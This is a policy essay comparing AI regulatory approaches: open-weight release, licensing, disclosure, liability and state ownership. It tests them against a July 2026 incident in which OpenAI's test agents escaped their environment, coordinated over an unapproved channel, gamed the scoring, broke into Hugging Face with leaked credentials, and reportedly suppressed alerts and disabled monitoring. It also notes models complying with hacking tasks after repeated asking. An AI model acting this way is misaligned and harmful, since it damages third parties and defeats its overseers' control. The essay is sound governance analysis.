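The hardest case for open competition is a dangerous open-weight model. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. People can copy and share the file, and run it on private machines that nobody else can monitor. They can also retrain the model to undo its refusals. The developer may release a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

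The safeguards in these models are weak even before anyone alters them. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but it usually complied after the testers asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

Being able to withdraw a model can be very valuable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model has a 2 per cent chance of containing a dangerous ability that testers missed, and that misuse of this ability would cost $500 million a month. If the model is closed and the developer notices the problem and withdraws it after a month, the expected loss is $10 million. If the weights are public and misuse continues for two years until defences improve, the expected loss is $240 million. Publishing the weights is then worthwhile only if openness brings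 at least $230 million in extra benefits.

AISI notes that users of an open-weight model can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task and rely on it without fear that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. A hospital or power company can also use such a model to search its software for flaws without sending the code to an outside company. Publicly built models such as Apertus offer the same advantages.

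Attackers can use the same abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Delivering updates faster would protect users against such attacks, whichever model an attacker used.

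The added risk of releasing an open-weight model depends partly on what is already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that analysts should compare an open model with the tools attackers already have, such as closed models and search engines. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, publishing another adds little risk. This reasoning can fail over a series of releases, because each model may seem harmless compared with the last even though the total increase in risk is large.

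A delay between closed and open release could keep many of the benefits while letting defenders use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI describes the current lag of four to seven months as a short window for this work, and it may be too short for organisations that replace software slowly.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade based on a similar sequence. American developers would get protection from antitrust claims when they cooperated on security, and in return would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent tests. The institute admits that these models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that this range is narrow. The plan also depends on those tests finding dangerous abilities before release.

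The US government has been inclined to leave open-weight models alone. In August 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the government's voluntary reviews would not cover them. That would spare smaller developers a burden, but it would also exempt the models for which a check before release matters most. In November, officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, which runs Airbnb's customer service agent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The United States had not restricted the Chinese models themselves.

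American rules cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its model weights. A ban on American open-weight releases would therefore leave foreign models in circulation and give businesses that want to run their own model another reason to choose a Chinese one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they target the right points in the supply chain.

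## One incident under each policy: the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Most of the policies described so far concern models that a company sells or publishes. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed reports on the break-in, so the policies can be compared using the same facts.

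### The warnings and the attack

OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it was measuring how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with safeguards.

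The agents were supposed to work without open internet access, but some gained it on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material useful for the test, and got in with the help of login details that users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level control of part of its live systems and copied four private collections of code.

Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unapproved channel. They found a way to cheat in the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. About 700 joined the attack, according to a legal complaint that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

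OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, tightened some controls and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

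Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

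OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and had shut down nearly all work with that family of research models by 23 July. Two days later it halted all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, but on 29 July it found another version running. According to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, the company says it has since slowed its AI development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

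### Investigations and lawsuits

Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate questions in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). The Senate inquiry had produced no known findings by early December. Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas when they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026).

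The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to a source quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. As of early December, the FTC was not known to have announced any violation.

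Three lawsuits rely on the break-in. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It did not ask for damages. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company's testing a public nuisance and wants it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. As of early December, there was no known ruling on the merits or settlement in any of the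 three cases.

### Seven policies compared

OpenAI's staff had the warnings and could have stopped the test under any of the policies, so the table shows who else would have known before 11 July and who else could have acted. All the answers are inferences from how each policy works.

| Policy | Who else would have known | Who else could have stopped it | Who would pay | Who would answer publicly |
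|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Ministers, if staff told them | Ministers | Taxpayers, if the law allowed a claim | A minister, unless the state kept the incident secret |
| Minority stake | Nobody, if the stake was passive | Nobody | OpenAI, with the state losing in proportion to its stake | OpenAI's executives |
| Release licence | Probably nobody | Nobody, unless testing also needed permission | OpenAI | OpenAI, and the regulator for any model it had approved |
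| Disclosure and audit | A regulator or auditor, if the rules covered early warnings | A regulator with emergency powers | OpenAI, through fines | OpenAI and its auditor |
| Liability | Nobody | A court, if someone had sued in time | OpenAI, if a claimant won | OpenAI, in court |
| Antitrust | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, under competition law | Nobody, under competition law |
| Open competition | Nobody | Nobody | OpenAI, under ordinary law | OpenAI, once the victim spoke out |

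This incident alone is not enough to rank the policies in general. It happened during a test, which makes a release licence look weak. A check before release would have been more likely to help with the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, because those attackers misused a product already on sale.

The break-in also caused no mass harm, so it cannot show whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe or whether officials would use an emergency power well. Katie Nadro, a lawyer quoted in Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026), said around the start of October that no reported incident of this kind had led to a confirmed breach of legally protected data belonging to others. The break-in came to light because the victim noticed it, and a policy that works in such a case may fail when nobody detects the intrusion.

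### A state laboratory and immunity from suit

If the US government had owned the laboratory, Hugging Face could have sued only with the government's consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim damages when federal employees are careless. The act excludes punitive damages and claims over "discretionary" decisions, meaning those that involve policy judgement.

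The exclusion can defeat very large claims. In 1947 fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded in the port of Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the victims could not recover damages, because the alleged mistakes were discretionary. Congress voted to compensate them two years later.

A decision to test models without some of their safeguards could well count as discretionary. The 27 June decision to let the test continue would be easier to challenge if a written rule had required staff to stop. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that employees have no discretion to break a specific mandatory rule.

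California would also have had trouble collecting penalties. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine a federal uranium plant for past pollution because Congress had not clearly allowed it. Congress amended the hazardous waste law that same year to allow such fines. It could likewise allow lawsuits and fines against a federally owned AI laboratory in the statute creating the laboratory.

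Secrecy would be harder to remove by law. After a military aircraft crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, citing military secrecy. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). When the report became public decades later, it showed that the Air Force had not fitted shields meant to prevent engine fires. The families argued that it contained no military secrets, but a court declined to reopen the case. A state laboratory that tested hacking tools could withhold its records on similar grounds, possibly with good reason.

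State ownership could also turn an accident into a diplomatic dispute. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, IBTimes UK reports in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If those models had belonged to a US government laboratory, Australia would have had to decide whether an ally had spied on it.

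One clear advantage of state ownership here is that a minister could have ordered the tests to stop without proving that OpenAI had broken any law. But the warnings did not reach OpenAI's own leaders in a form they understood, and a minister would have been even further from the tests. To know when to give the order, the minister would have needed an inspector who received the alerts directly.

### A licence for a model nobody meant to sell

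A regulator that licensed releases could have done its job perfectly without examining the main research model or the version of GPT-5.6 Sol used in the test. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so it would not have applied for a licence. A licence for GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered the version with safeguards, but the agents in the test ran without some of them.

Licensing might even lead to more tests of this kind, because a regulator that wants to know what a model can do if its safeguards fail has to ask someone to run it without them. American law deals with a similar problem in biology by making laboratories register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens. An AI regulator could likewise approve test sites before accepting their results.

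An inspection might not have been enough, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. A permit condition requiring OpenAI to halt a test whenever agents left their assigned environment would probably have helped more. It would have applied in May and again on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. *Certified Safe*, which would require permission before training, could include a rule like this, but a licence that starts at release could not.

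### When the reporting clock starts

California's SB 53 was already in force, but its duty to report a loss of control probably did not apply, since no death or injury was reported. A separate duty covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but it is unclear whether that duty applies to these agents. If the law had required a report on any loss of control, the deadline would have depended on which event counted as the discovery.

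| Event that starts the clock | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: staff notice unapproved internet use | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: monitoring tool raises an alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: staff find that agents control a service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

Under a 72-hour rule, officials would have received a warning before the attack if the deadline had run from any of the first three events. If it had run from the last event, they would have learned less from the report than from the news. A reporting law therefore has to define which early sign triggers the duty to report, and reporting at that stage will produce some false alarms.

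Even if officials had known in June that a few agents had unapproved internet access, they probably could not have stopped the test, because the FRONTIER Act allows suspension only for an imminent catastrophic risk. They could still have asked why the test was continuing, a question that OpenAI's staff had answered too quickly.

A routine audit could easily have missed the problem. The agents used their message channel for 59 days before the attack, from 13 May to 11 July. An auditor visiting on one random day of the year would have had about a 16 per cent chance of arriving in that period, or about 32 per cent with two evenly spaced visits. The company's alerts might also be unreliable evidence for an auditor. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

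The outside investigation in August was brief and narrow in scope. Two employees of METR, a research group that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they identified. But OpenAI had asked them to study only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their task did not include the earlier warnings. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

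Bonta has legal powers that those investigators lacked, but he still complains of too little information. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. These reports do not establish that there were 80 successful attacks. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

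### A victim that chose not to sue

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it has not joined any of the three suits. In July it asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said a company with about 200 staff had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with a leading AI developer (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026). OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed, according to Infobae.

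Hugging Face could still decide to sue, since California's anti-hacking law gives victims three years to do so. But if Nvidia, an OpenAI investor, completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will control the strongest claim against OpenAI. Nvidia may have good commercial reasons not to pursue that claim, but they would have little to do with deterring another break-in.

Public authorities can sue when a victim does not, though the fixed penalties are small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Counting each of the 700 agents as a violation would raise the total to $3.5 million, or about 46 minutes of revenue. An order to surrender profits or change how OpenAI runs its tests could cost far more.

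The claimants have an advantage that earlier victims of software failures lacked, because a California law, AB 316, prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. They still have to prove the rest of their case, and the nonprofit has to show that it suffered enough harm to sue. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the break-in.

Florida's request would go beyond compensation. If a judge barred OpenAI from developing models without approved safeguards, the order would work like a licence covering development as well as release. A judge with no technical staff would have to decide who could approve the safeguards. The order would bind only OpenAI, so its competitors could test as before.

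### What competition contributed

Competition may have helped to expose the break-in, though it did not prevent it. Hugging Face was an independent company with its own reasons to disclose the attack, and it did so five days before OpenAI. Anthropic then checked its own records and reported incidents too. Antitrust law did not prevent any of these disclosures.

Investors seem to have punished OpenAI mildly, if at all. Its valuation rose by almost half between March and November, although the company had hoped for more. Its customers lost no data in the break-in, so they had little reason to leave.

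Splitting OpenAI from its suppliers or breaking it into smaller companies might not have prevented the attack either. Each successor would still have needed to test its models, and a smaller one might have had fewer people to watch the alerts.

### Which policies help each other

Disclosure makes liability more effective. The complaints against OpenAI quote its own account of the test, and claimants could hardly have learned any other way that staff had let the test continue after an alert. But the threat of lawsuits gives the next company a reason to write a less candid report.

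American aviation law has a way to reduce that conflict. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and claimants may not use its conclusions as evidence in a damages case, although they may use many of the facts its investigators collect. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* proposed giving outsiders the same access at AI companies, by law if necessary. A new House caucus plans to assess the causes of AI incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, but a group of lawmakers is a poor substitute for full-time investigators.

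Permits for dangerous tests would work well with audits, because a permit could set conditions and an auditor could check them between inspections. They would work less well with liability if approval became a complete defence. If a regulator had approved OpenAI's test site in April, the company would then have had an excuse for ignoring what its staff saw in May. Approval should therefore not protect a developer that carries on after a later warning.

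A public shareholding would give the FTC a conflict of interest, because it would be investigating a company that the government partly owned. California's attorney general would not have that conflict if only the federal government held the shares, which is a reason to let states keep their power to sue.

Antitrust can support disclosure by keeping potential victims independent of developers. If Nvidia had already owned Hugging Face in July, it would have had to choose between disclosing the attack promptly and protecting its investment in OpenAI. It might have disclosed the attack anyway, but the public would have depended on a company with a financial stake in both Hugging Face and OpenAI.
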